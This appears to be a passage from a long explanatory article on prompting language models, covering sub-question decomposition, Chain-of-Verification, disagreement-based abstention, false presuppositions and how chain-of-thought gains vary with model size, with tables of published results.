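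In one test, the model had to insert a mistake into one step of its reasoning, continue from there and answer again. If the answer stays the same, the model probably wasn't relying on that step. In another test, the user's message included a wrong suggestion, beginning "I think the correct answer is". The model never mentioned the suggestion in its reasoning, so any fall in accuracy shows that the reasoning left out something that influenced the answer.

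| Method | Normal accuracy | Answers changed by an inserted mistake | Accuracy lost to a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer after examples | 79.7% | – | 16.6 points |
| Chain of thought | 86.0% | 9.6% | 21.3 points |
| Sub-questions in one context | 85.6% | 28.7% | 29.1 points |
| Sub-questions in separate contexts | 81.8% | 33.6% | 9.2 points |

Sub-questions affected the answer much more than free-form steps did. A third test, which cut the reasoning short, showed a clear difference only when the model answered sub-questions in separate contexts. In that case, the model needed more of its reasoning to reach the same answer.

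The suggestion test shows the benefit of answering each part in a separate context. If a user writes that the Opera House's architect was probably born in Sydney, a model working in one context has that remark in its input while it answers every part. If the model receives only "Which city was Jørn Utzon born in?", the remark can't affect its answer to that part. The suggestion is still included in the planning stage and the final call, which may explain the remaining loss of 9.2 points.

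Making the answer depend on the reasoning also has a drawback, because errors in the reasoning then carry over to the answer. With a chain of thought, the model kept its answer about nine times out of ten after a mistake was inserted, and many of those answers were presumably right. When the reasoning determines the answer, the answer is easier to check, but someone has to check it to catch the errors.

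Using separate contexts also lowered accuracy by 3.8 points compared with using the same format in one context. The model sometimes wrote a sub-question that made no sense on its own, then repeated it instead of fixing it. For example, a model given only "Which city was Utzon born in?" might answer about Jørn Utzon's son Jan, who is also an architect.

Newer models can still lose accuracy when each sub-question gets its own call. In *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models human-checked sub-questions, either all in one call or one per call. The models answered 1,433 questions from six multi-hop tests closed-book. GPT-5.1 did worse with separate calls on all six tests, and its accuracy on MuSiQue fell from 54.3% with a single call to 46.1% with separate ones. Llama 3.1 8B did better with separate calls on all six, improving from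 39.8% to 48.0% on one of them. Separate calls may help a small model by giving it less text to keep track of, but hurt a stronger model by removing context it could use.

### How errors add up

Errors compound over sub-questions as they do over a long chain of reasoning. A model that gets each of three independent steps right 90% of the time gets all three right only 73% of the time. This limits how much splitting can help, though splitting doesn't create the problem, since a direct answer needs the same facts.

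Suppose a model knows each of two facts with 90% probability, so it knows both for 81% of questions. With a compositionality gap of 40%, it would answer about 49% of the questions correctly without splitting, leaving aside lucky guesses. Perfect splitting would raise that to 81%. With a gap of 5%, it would already answer 77% correctly, so splitting could add at most 4 points. A few misunderstood sub-questions could easily cancel out that gain. This may partly explain why the accuracy gains largely vanish in frontier models, as Madhwal and colleagues found.

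Asking the model to review its work at the end can catch some errors. In *SG-FSM*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) had models write one sub-question at a time and look for each answer in supplied passages. On HotpotQA, a multi-hop test, GPT-3.5 matched the reference answer on 31.9% of questions when it answered directly and 24.5% when it split them up without a review. When the researchers then gave it the list of sub-questions, answers and evidence to check, the score rose to 33.3%. On the harder MuSiQue, splitting alone raised the score from 19.2% to 23.1%, and the review added another 3.6 points.

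### When the plan is wrong

A model can answer every sub-question correctly and still get the original question wrong if it chose the wrong sub-questions. Zhou and colleagues found that the model could solve almost all the GSM8K problems it had failed if a person split them into parts, so most of the difficulty was evidently in working out the split. They also found that example splits don't transfer well to other kinds of problems. A prompt that shows how to split math word problems doesn't teach a model to handle "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", where it first has to think of comparing when Aristotle lived with when laptops were invented.

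More recent models plan fairly well. Madhwal and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B write its own sub-questions, checked 120 of its plans by hand, and judged 103 (86%) valid. If an invalid plan always led to a wrong answer, the 81% in the example above would fall to about 70%. The researchers consider weaker models less reliable planners, although those models gain most from a good plan.

Asking too many sub-questions can be as bad as asking the wrong ones. The SG-FSM experiments included SP-CoT, an older prompting method that also splits questions. Asked whether *Blind Shaft* or *The Mask of Fu Manchu* came out first, the model wrote a long series of overlapping sub-questions and found both years, 2003 and 1932, but never compared them. GPT-3.5 scored 14.4% on MuSiQue with SP-CoT, lower than when it answered directly. Some of the loss came from replies in a format the marking program couldn't read.

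*Hi-Q* (2026) had a model with retrieval split each MuSiQue question in several ways and vote on the answer. Accuracy was only slightly higher than with a single plan, while the computation required grew almost in proportion to the number of plans. The paper concludes that early planning errors rarely survive to the final answer. Another possible explanation is that the plans, all written by one model, tended to share the same errors, which voting can't correct.

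### Sub-questions that assume something false

A presupposition is something a question takes for granted. *If We May De-Presuppose* (Roy Dipta and Ferraro, 2025) gives the example of a claim that a Bollywood film won an Oscar in 1928. A model splitting this claim into sub-questions might ask "Which Bollywood movie has won the Oscar in 1928?", which assumes both that there were Oscars that year and that a Bollywood film won one. The first Oscars were awarded in 1929. A model that answers the sub-question as written will probably name a film.

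Roy Dipta and Ferraro therefore added a step in which the model rewrites its sub-questions to remove such assumptions. The example becomes three questions: whether there was an Oscar in 1928, if so, whether a Bollywood film won it, and which film that was. The model then uses these questions as a guide when comparing the claim with supplied evidence.

The authors report improvements of 2 to 5%, but most of the gain came from splitting the claim into sub-questions. Across the nine combinations of prompt and dataset in their main results, ordinary sub-questions raised accuracy by 3.0 points on average. Removing presuppositions from them added only another 0.3 points on average and lowered accuracy in two of the nine. Having the model answer each sub-question before judging the claim often made the results worse, probably because wrong answers carried over into the verdict.

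Presuppositions can still do harm despite the small average, because most sub-questions probably don't contain a false one. When one does, accuracy depends heavily on the wording. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) asked models about false claims in five ways, from a neutral question to one that strongly assumed the claim was true. As the assumption got stronger, Qwen3 8B's accuracy fell from 74.7% to 36.5% without thinking and from 80.0% to 55.2% with thinking. Answering a loaded sub-question in a separate context could make this worse, because the model doesn't see the original wording, which might have raised doubts.

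Checking every assumption in a question can lead a model to reject true ones, as Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) found in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*. When they gave Gemini 3 Flash assumptions from questions about cancer, without any documents, it rejected 93% of the false ones but accepted only 33% of the true ones. On simpler facts from a public database, it accepted 74% of the true ones. Methods that caught more false assumptions were usually worse at answering ordinary questions, because they "corrected" users who were right.

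The balance depends on how common false assumptions are. The researchers found them in about 13 of 100 real questions that people had asked chatbots. They combined the scores for the two kinds of question in that proportion:

overall score = 0.13 × (score with a false assumption) + 0.87 × (score without one)

By this measure, simply asking the question did best, and asking the model to look for false assumptions first did worst. A sample of 100 is small, and the researchers expect a higher share in fields such as medicine and law. The formula also gives needless corrections and missed false assumptions equal weight, which may be wrong when a patient asks about cancer treatment.

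## Can sub-questions expose an invented answer?

Sub-questions can also expose an invented answer, because a model that has made one up often gives a different answer when asked about the same fact in another way. One method uses such conflicts to correct a draft, and another uses them to decide when to answer "I don't know". Neither method catches an error that the model repeats every time.

### Checking a draft with questions

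In Chain-of-Verification, a model drafts an answer, writes questions that check its facts, answers those questions and then revises the draft. *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a request for politicians born in New York. ChatGPT's draft listed Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg. When asked separately where each was born, ChatGPT correctly answered Chicago for Clinton and Boston for Bloomberg, so the revised list could leave both out.

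The researchers tested the method on Llama 65B, an open model from early 2023, and varied how much context the model had while it answered the checking questions. The figures for lists are the share of names that were correct, and those for biographies are the share of facts that an automatic fact-checker confirmed.

| Version | Lists from Wikidata | Lists from Wikipedia categories | Biographies |
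|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 17% | 12% | 55.9% |
| Model sees its draft | 29% | 15% | 60.8% |
| Draft hidden, all questions together | 36% | 21% | – |
| Draft hidden, each question separate | 32% | 22% | 63.7% |
| The same, plus an explicit comparison with the draft | – | – | 71.4% |

The gains on lists came from deleting names. Across the 56 Wikidata questions, the drafts contained about 33 right names and 165 wrong ones, and the best version kept about 21 right and 38 wrong. It removed about 11 wrong names for each right one it lost, but the average list shrank to about one name. Biographies also got shorter, from 16.6 facts to 12.3. Based on the published averages, wrong facts fell from about 7 to between 3 and 4 per biography, while right ones stayed at about 9. On 418 closed-book questions with several answers each, the method both added right answers and removed wrong ones.

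Only about 17% of the names in the original Wikidata lists were right, but the model answered about 70% of the checking questions correctly. The two tasks use the same fact in opposite directions. Text about Clinton often gives her birthplace, but text about New York probably mentions her birth much less often, because she wasn't born there. A checking question lets the model start from the name, and it recalls the fact more reliably in that direction.

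### Why the model shouldn't see its draft

If the draft is in the prompt, the model tends to copy the draft's mistakes into the answers meant to check it. Hiding the draft improved the results on all three tasks in the table. For biographies, however, explicitly comparing the answers with the draft at the end added 7.7 points, more than the 2.9 points from hiding the draft. A model can apparently answer a checking question correctly and still not detect that the answer contradicts the draft.

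Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, found that models are also worse at correcting an error when it appears in their own reply. Tsui placed identical errors either in the user's message or in the model's reply, and measured

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in its own reply) ÷ (accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

A model that recovers from 80% of the errors in the user's message but only 28% of those in its own reply has a blind spot of 65%. The average for 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%, so the models were often able to correct themselves but didn't.

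Most of these errors were planted, though. When Tsui took errors that models had made naturally and moved them to the user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, which suggests that moving an error doesn't help much if the model treats it as correct.

Precision also depended on the form of the question. On the Wikipedia lists, it was 22% with separate open questions, such as "Where was she born?", and 19% with yes-or-no questions. Dhuliawala and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT tended to agree with whatever fact a yes-or-no question contained.

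Yes-or-no questions should have an advantage, since recognising a fact is easier than recalling it, but they could approve an outdated answer. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to judge statements about a fact before they could produce it. After training on a changed version of a fact, they gave the new answer to open questions but accepted both the old and the new one in yes-or-no questions.

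### Chain-of-Verification on newer models

The method did much worse in a July 2026 chemistry test. In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026) ran it on Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Qwen3-235B, without database access. The figures are false-answer rates averaged over the four models.

| Fact requested | Without the check | With the check |
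|---|---|---|
| Molecular formula | 21.7% | 18.8% |
| Crystal symmetry group | 5.8% | 6.0% |
| Energy of formation | 31.3% | 29.5% |

The check needed four calls per answer and made little difference. The type of question probably explains part of this. A biography contains many facts that a model can check one by one, but a molecular formula is a single fact, so a checking question can do little more than repeat the original question. Many of the errors also involved recently developed compounds, whose formulas the models may never have learned.

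When Polat and colleagues instead checked the formulas against a database and gave the model the correct value whenever its own was wrong, the false-answer rate fell from 22% to 4%. This is no longer a closed-book method, but it shows that the models lacked the fact and readily corrected their answers once they had it.

Reasoning problems are different because the question supplies the facts. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) told eight open models that their solutions were wrong and asked them to find the first faulty step and continue from just before it. They report gains of 15% to 31%. When the models weren't told which solutions were wrong, they had to detect the errors themselves, which the researchers identify as the main obstacle.

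### Accuracy with ready-made sub-questions

Madhwal and colleagues drop the revision step. They compare a direct answer with one reached through sub-questions, and withhold the direct answer if the two conflict. People had checked the sub-questions first, so a bad breakdown of the question couldn't cause a conflict. The 1,433 questions came from Bamboogle (123), CRAG (163), FRAMES (293), HotpotQA (274), Mintaka (298) and MuSiQue (282).

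The table gives accuracy on the set where splitting questions helped most and on the hardest set. Each cell lists accuracy for direct answers, then for sub-questions in one call, then for sub-questions in separate calls.

| Model | Bamboogle | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 15.6%, 35.8%, 36.6% | 12.8%, 20.3%, 13.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 12.2%, 37.4%, 32.8% | 11.7%, 13.5%, 15.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.3%, 39.8%, 48.0% | 9.2%, 16.2%, 16.4% |
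| Qwen3 32B | 18.7%, 44.7%, 43.9% | 16.0%, 22.2%, 19.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.5%, 72.4%, 68.3% | 24.5%, 34.0%, 31.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 31.7%, 58.5%, 61.0% | 23.1%, 25.9%, 26.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 84.5%, 87.8%, 87.0% | 53.9%, 54.3%, 46.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.7%, 75.6%, 80.5% | 37.2%, 37.6%, 35.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.4%, 87.0%, 86.9% | 47.5%, 52.5%, 45.5% |

Splitting questions into sub-questions raised Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on Bamboogle by as much as 26.8 points. On MuSiQue, it raised GPT-5.1's accuracy by 0.4 points when done in one call but lowered it by 7.8 points when done in separate calls.

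The gains for the open models may not come from the sub-questions alone. The direct prompt told models to give a one-line answer without showing their reasoning, and the one-call version also included worked examples. The study had no ordinary step-by-step prompt for comparison, so writing out any intermediate facts might have helped almost as much. GPT-5.1 ran at medium reasoning effort, so it could reason before giving even its direct answers.

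### Abstaining when two answers disagree

The rule, which Madhwal and colleagues call disagreement-based abstention, assumes that a model recalls a fact it knows in the same way each time, whereas its inventions vary. It has three steps:

1. Ask the question directly.
2. Ask it again through the sub-questions.
3. If the final answers mean the same thing, give the direct answer. Otherwise, say "I don't know".

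One Bamboogle question asked what year work started on the world's second-longest road tunnel. GPT-5.1 answered 2002 directly. Given the sub-questions, it named the Yamate Tunnel in Tokyo and then gave 1992 as the year work began. The answers conflict, so the rule returns "I don't know". This withholds the correct answer, 1992, along with the wrong one, because the conflict doesn't show which is correct.

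The rule can also withhold a correct answer, which counts as over-abstention. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly answered 5 August 1948 when asked for the birth date of the cover artist of *The Savage Frontier*. With sub-questions, it named the wrong artist, Keith Parkinson, and gave his birth date, which conflicted with the direct answer.

To score the rule, the researchers treated it as an error detector. Precision is the share of withheld answers that were wrong, and recall is the share of wrong answers that the rule withheld. F1 combines them:

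F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

They compared it with two methods that use less compute. The first follows the model's direct answer with the question "Are you sure regarding the correctness of your claim?" and withholds the answer if the model says no. The second is an instruction that permits the model to answer "I don't know", with 15 examples. Four of the examples give that answer to questions the same model had previously got wrong.

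GPT-5.1 got 19 of the 123 Bamboogle questions wrong when it answered directly. The counts below follow from the published rates.

| Method | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers withheld | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement, sub-questions in one call | 12 of 19 | 2 of 104 | 0.73 |
| Disagreement, sub-questions in separate calls | 9 of 19 | 4 of 104 | 0.56 |
| "Are you sure?" | 7 of 19 | 4 of 104 | 0.47 |
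| "I don't know" examples | 6 of 19 | 3 of 104 | 0.43 |

With the best version of the rule, the model answered 89% of the questions, and its false-answer rate fell from 15% to 6%. The rule withheld six wrong answers for each right one, which is a good tradeoff. But the comparison with the other methods is based on only 19 errors, so the differences could be partly due to chance.

The larger sets provide better evidence. The next table shows GPT-5.1's results on all six, using sub-questions in one call.

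| Set | Direct accuracy | Coverage with the rule | F1, disagreement | F1, "Are you sure?" | F1, "I don't know" examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bamboogle | 84.5% | 88.6% | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Mintaka | 86.2% | 93.6% | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| HotpotQA | 73.7% | 78.5% | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| FRAMES | 72.3% | 79.3% | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| CRAG | 65.0% | 81.6% | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| MuSiQue | 53.9% | 64.9% | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.27 |

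The rule clearly beat both alternatives on HotpotQA and MuSiQue. On MuSiQue, it reduced the share of GPT-5.1's answers that were wrong from 46% to about 30%, but right answers also fell from 54% to about 45% of all questions. Since nearly a third of the answers given were still wrong, agreement between two routes is far from proof that an answer is right.

### Results for weaker models

F1 is misleading for models that are usually wrong. Qwen3 8B answered 88% of the Bamboogle questions incorrectly, so always answering "I don't know" would have an F1 of 0.93, the same as the disagreement rule. AUROC is more informative here because always abstaining would score only 50%. The rule scored 82%, so it did separate right answers from wrong ones, but it let the model answer only 18% of the questions.

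For Llama 3.3 70B, the rule also loses the accuracy gained by splitting questions. The researchers always returned or withheld the direct answer, even for models whose answers improved greatly with sub-questions. With the rule, the model answers about 42% of Bamboogle questions correctly and about 6% incorrectly, and withholds the rest. Using the sub-question answers without abstaining would give 72% right and 28% wrong. Someone who can check the answers would probably prefer that, but someone who can't might prefer the rule.

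### Errors that the model repeats

The rule did worse than both alternatives on CRAG. GPT-5.1 got about 57 of the 163 questions wrong, and on about 34 of those it gave the same wrong answer by both routes. The rule detected the other 23. Asking "Are you sure?" detected more than half of the errors, so the model sometimes expressed doubt about an answer that it gave consistently. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed the same pattern on CRAG, with an F1 of 0.45 for the rule and 0.66 for "Are you sure?".

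One possible reason is that CRAG includes facts that change slowly. A model trained on an outdated fact would give it whether asked directly or through sub-questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro made a related mistake on a Mintaka question about the tallest building in the state that contains Yosemite National Park. It correctly answered Wilshire Grand Center when asked directly, but answered Salesforce Tower with sub-questions. If it had given the outdated answer both times, the rule would not have flagged it.

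The two methods miss different errors, so Madhwal and colleagues also tried withholding an answer if either method flagged it. This increased GPT-5.1's F1 on CRAG to 0.75. But on Bamboogle the combination scored 0.67, below the 0.73 for disagreement alone, because adding "Are you sure?" caught no further errors and led to more right answers being withheld.

Consistency checks in general are weak at detecting errors that a model repeats. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked models each question 16 times and separated the errors that recurred every time from those that varied. A detector based on disagreement had an AUROC of 82% to 92% on the varying errors but only 36% to 54% on the repeated ones. This gap is largely a result of sorting the errors by whether the answers varied.

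A second model might help, because repeated errors are often specific to one model. When Qwen2.5 14B made such an error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. Tan and colleagues therefore trained a detector on a second model's internal activity. Comparing the two models' answers would be easier, but they didn't test that.

### What a conflict cannot provide

A conflict between the direct answer and the sub-question answer can expose an error without revealing the right answer. Both answers were wrong in 67% of the conflicts that Madhwal and colleagues examined for GPT-5.1, and in about the same share for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For example, GPT-5.1 gave the area of the most populous city in Punjab as 159 km² when asked directly and 1,772 km² when asked sub-questions, while the reference answer was 310 km². Only the direct answer was right in 17.6% of GPT-5.1's conflicts,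 and only the sub-question answer in 15.3%. Switching to the sub-question answer would have made the model slightly less accurate, so abstaining is the sensible response.

Polat and colleagues had the same problem when they made models try again after repeated samples disagreed. Only 46% of the flagged formation energies were correct after the new attempt. Disagreement also flagged 94% of the values that Claude Sonnet 5 had got right. Numbers like these can vary between samples even when the main answer is correct, so disagreement is a better sign of error in names and dates than in estimated quantities.

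Ordinary users also won't have sub-questions that a person has checked. A model can write its own, but the researchers didn't test the rule with those. Faulty sub-questions would probably cause extra conflicts and make the rule withhold more right answers. They could also cause false agreement if they contain the same misunderstanding as the direct answer.

### What each method costs

The disagreement rule used 5.64 times as many tokens as a direct answer. The figures are averages over all the models and test sets.

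| Method | Calls | Input tokens | Output tokens | Total tokens | Relative to a direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 1 | 634 | 199 | 833 | 1.00 |
| "I don't know" examples | 1 | 753 | 210 | 963 | 1.16 |
| "Are you sure?" | 2 | 706 | 348 | 1,054 | 1.26 |
| Disagreement, one call for all sub-questions | 4 | 4,197 | 505 | 4,702 | 5.64 |
| Disagreement, separate calls | 6.4 | 4,374 | 538 | 4,912 | 5.89 |
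| Self-consistency | 8 | 4,610 | 810 | 5,420 | 6.51 |

Most of the extra tokens are input tokens, which providers usually charge less for. If output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, the one-call version would cost about 4.1 times as much as a direct answer, "Are you sure?" about 1.5 times and self-consistency about 5.3 times. Adding "Are you sure?" to the disagreement rule costs little, so combining the two makes most sense where repeated errors are likely.

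The main comparison used a cut-off that put self-consistency at a disadvantage. The researchers sampled seven direct answers and abstained only if fewer than four agreed. GPT-5.1's answers rarely varied that much, so this caught just 5% of its errors on MuSiQue. Self-consistency did much better when the researchers chose the best cut-off afterwards, usually six or seven matching answers. Its average F1 on three sets was then 0.67 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, against 0.61 for disagreement, but it still did worse than disagreement for the three open models tested. The researchers didn't report this test for GPT-5.1, so the GPT-5.1 results don't show whether sub-questions are a better check than requiring nearly all the repeated direct answers to match.

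Developers can also train a model to do the checking within a single reply. Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, trained small models to draft an answer, ask themselves a checking question, answer the original question again and abstain if the two answers conflict. On TriviaQA, one version of this training reduced Gemma 2 9B's wrong answers from 22.0% to 10.0% of all questions, while right answers fell from 77.0% to 74.7%. Sampling several answers from the untrained model and abstaining when they disagreed gave 74.0% right and 11.3% wrong, so for this model the main benefit of training was that it avoided the extra calls. Qwen2.5 7B gained more from training, which gave 61.1% right and 10.5% wrong, compared with 54.9% right and 6.9% wrong from sampling.

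## How do the gains depend on model size?

In 2022, step-by-step prompts helped only very large language models. Small models can now benefit from written steps too, largely because developers train them on worked solutions. Splitting a question into parts helps weaker models most. How readily a model says "I don't know" seems to depend more on its training than on its size.

### The results of 2022

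Wei and colleagues tested worked examples on several sizes of GPT-3 and PaLM, and Kojima and colleagues did the same with "Let's think step by step". The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, first without written steps, then with them. The GPT-3 sizes are the researchers' best guesses.

| Model and parameters | Worked examples | "Let's think step by step" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 350 million | 2.2% → 0.5% | – |
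| GPT-3, 1.3 billion | 2.4% → 0.5% | – |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 4.0% → 2.4% | – |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 15.6% → 46.9% | 10.4% → 40.7% |
| PaLM, 8 billion | 4.9% → 4.1% | 2.1% → 2.4% |
| PaLM, 62 billion | 9.6% → 29.9% | 7.0% → 10.5% |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 17.9% → 56.9% | 12.5% → 43.0% |

Worked examples slightly lowered the accuracy of every model below 10 billion parameters, but both methods at least tripled the accuracy of the largest models. Wei and colleagues concluded that chain-of-thought prompting only improves performance at around 100 billion parameters.

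That figure is approximate, since worked examples also tripled the accuracy of PaLM 62B, which gained only 3.5 points from the phrase alone. The limit also depended on the task. On the easier problems of MultiArith, worked examples raised PaLM 62B from 7.3% to 73.7% and PaLM 8B from 4.2% to 15.8%. PaLM 8B gained 20 points at judging whether a sentence about sport was plausible.

When Wei and colleagues read the small models' reasoning, they found it fluent but illogical. Some replies repeated themselves or never reached an answer. Small models were also bad at arithmetic, but this explains only part of the problem. Wei and colleagues used a calculator to redo the sums in the steps written by UL2, a 20-billion-parameter Google model. This raised accuracy from 19.1% to 42.7% on a set of mostly easy problems, but only from 4.4% to 6.9% on GSM8K, so the steps themselves must usually have been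 wrong on GSM8K.

When asked how many 6-inch pieces someone can cut from a 4-foot wire, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM model multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24. The 540-billion-parameter version converted 4 feet to 48 inches, divided by 6 and answered 8. In a sample of 45 errors by the smaller model, 20 were misunderstandings of this kind and 18 were missing steps. The larger model corrected many of both.

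Training mattered too. Kojima and colleagues tested three versions of the largest GPT-3, presumably all the same size, on MultiArith. Adding "Let's think step by step" raised the original's accuracy from 3.3% to 19.0%, that of the first version trained to follow instructions from 8.0% to 47.8%, and that of the next from 17.7% to 78.7%. With the same prompt, the original and the last version differed by about 60 points.

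### Sudden ability or strict marking?

The jump in the table became a leading example of what Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called emergence. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, they defined an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. They applied the term to prompting techniques that make no difference, or do harm, until a model is large enough. They list chain-of-thought prompting for word problems as emerging at 68 billion parameters, and both "Let's think step by step" and least-to-most prompting at 175 billion.

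In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that strict marking creates most of these jumps. Suppose an answer has L tokens, the model gets each one right with probability p, and the answer counts only if every token is right. Then, if the tokens are roughly independent,

accuracy ≈ p^L

If a model gets each token right with independent probability p, its accuracy on a five-token answer is 3% at p = 0.5, 33% at p = 0.8 and 77% at p = 0.95. Per-token accuracy could therefore rise steadily with model size while the skill appears to emerge suddenly.

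Schaeffer and colleagues tested this by having GPT-3 models of different sizes multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. Accuracy on the longer answers jumped at the largest size, but the number of wrong tokens in the same answers fell smoothly as size increased. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance. The researchers also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities others had identified in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under just two scoring methods, both of which give no partial credit.

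Wei and colleagues had already found, on six BIG-Bench tasks, that small models assigned increasing probability to the right answers before their scores began to rise. But they thought strict marking was at best part of the explanation, because it doesn't account for the improvement in the intermediate steps.

In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, a blog post written the following year, Wei added that people often want exact answers. If someone asks for 15 + 23, there is little point in giving 37 partial credit. Wei also pointed out that the effect of chain-of-thought prompting reverses with model size, since writing steps makes small models do worse and large models do much better.

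Schaeffer and colleagues' experiments didn't cover that reversal, but a version of their argument can explain it. Suppose every GSM8K problem took four steps and a model had to get all of them right. PaLM's scores with worked examples would then correspond to success rates of about 45%, 74% and 87% per step at the three sizes, a rise without any dramatic jump. Direct answers improved much more slowly, from 5% to 18%, so written steps would start slightly worse and end far better. This is only an illustration, since real problems vary in length and three sizes are too few to show the shape of a curve. Each PaLM model is also about eight times the size of the one before, so a gradual rise between them could easily be missed.

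Later work suggests that some jumps are real. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compared models by how well they predict text instead of by size. On two multiple-choice exams, scores rose sharply once prediction error fell below a certain level, even under two measures that give partial credit.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, disagree with both camps. They trained hundreds of small networks on addition, changing only the random starting point, and tested them on longer numbers than those in training. At many sizes the networks fell into two groups, one that had learned to handle longer numbers and one that hadn't. The share of successes grew gradually with size. Someone who trained only one network at each size, as developers of large models usually do, could see either a sudden jump or a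 smooth rise, depending on luck. The two groups remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with a continuous measure of error.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines what changes inside a model at such a moment. It covers five sizes of Pythia, a family of open models, with ten training runs of each. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. The models with 160 or 410 million parameters learned it in every run, while some of the smaller models never did. The skill appeared abruptly, at a different point in each run, just as the model learned which earlier tokens to attend to. When the researchers copied those attention patterns into a version saved shortly before the jump, that version immediately gained most of the skill.

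These networks are thousands of times smaller than PaLM 540B and their tasks are much simpler than word problems, so nobody has shown that chain-of-thought reasoning arises in the same way. Still, strict marking now seems likely to exaggerate some jumps, while others probably reflect something a model either learned or didn't. Both sides accept the measurements, and under either explanation, asking a small model for written steps was not worthwhile in 2022.

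### How small models learned to reason

That advice is out of date, and the limit never applied to models trained to write steps. Wei and colleagues noted in their paper on emergence that an earlier experiment had trained models to write out the intermediate results of eight-digit additions, which helped models with as few as 40 million parameters.

Distillation applies this idea to reasoning in general. A large model writes worked solutions to many problems, and developers train a small model to reproduce them. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this in January 2025 with R1, its 671-billion-parameter reasoning model. According to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), small models improved more from training on R1's solutions than from the trial-and-error training that had produced R1.

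Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) went further with VibeThinker-1.5B in *Tiny Model, Big Logic*. The table compares it with R1 and with three of R1's distilled versions, whose scores come from *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025). AIME is a difficult mathematics competition for American high-school students.

| Model | Parameters | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker's base model | 1.5 billion | 6.7% | 4.3% |
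| R1, distilled | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | – |
| R1, distilled | 7 billion | 55.5% | – |
| R1, distilled | 14 billion | 69.7% | – |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 79.8% | 70.0% |
| VibeThinker-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 80.3% | 74.4% |

Size still matters among models trained the same way, as the three distilled versions show. But VibeThinker scored 51 points higher than the distilled model of its own size and slightly higher than a model over 400 times larger.

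The researchers first trained the model on worked solutions, favouring versions that produced a wide variety of approaches over those that were most often right at the first attempt. They then used reinforcement learning, concentrating on problems that the model solved about half the time, where it had most to learn. The training cost $7,800, presumably not counting the base model.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that small models remain considerably behind large ones in general knowledge, which is a serious limitation for reducing hallucination. A small model can learn one method for solving equations and apply it to many problems, but it has to store each person's birthday separately, and it has less room for such facts than a large model. On TriviaQA, for example, the smallest Qwen3 model with thinking answered only about half as many questions correctly as the largest one without thinking.

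### Step-by-step prompts on today's small models

Small models without such special training can now benefit from written steps too. In Mehrafarin and Konstas's tests, written steps added over 20 points on average for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, both well below the old size limit. Their training data probably included far more worked solutions than PaLM's.

Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, compared ordinary questions with and without "Let's think step by step" on models that had no reasoning training. Some of their GSM8K results follow.

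| Model | Plain question | With the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 77.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 86.2% | 85.2% |
| Phi-4 14B | 87.7% | 87.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 86.6% | 87.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.5% | 88.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 86.8% | 87.0% |

The phrase made almost no difference at any size. A model with 12 billion parameters now gets 86% of these problems right without being asked for steps, while PaLM 540B got 57% with worked examples. The plain prompt didn't forbid reasoning, so the models were probably writing steps in both conditions, as Ariel and colleagues found with other models. Mehrafarin and Konstas compared steps with direct answers, which explains why their gains are much larger.

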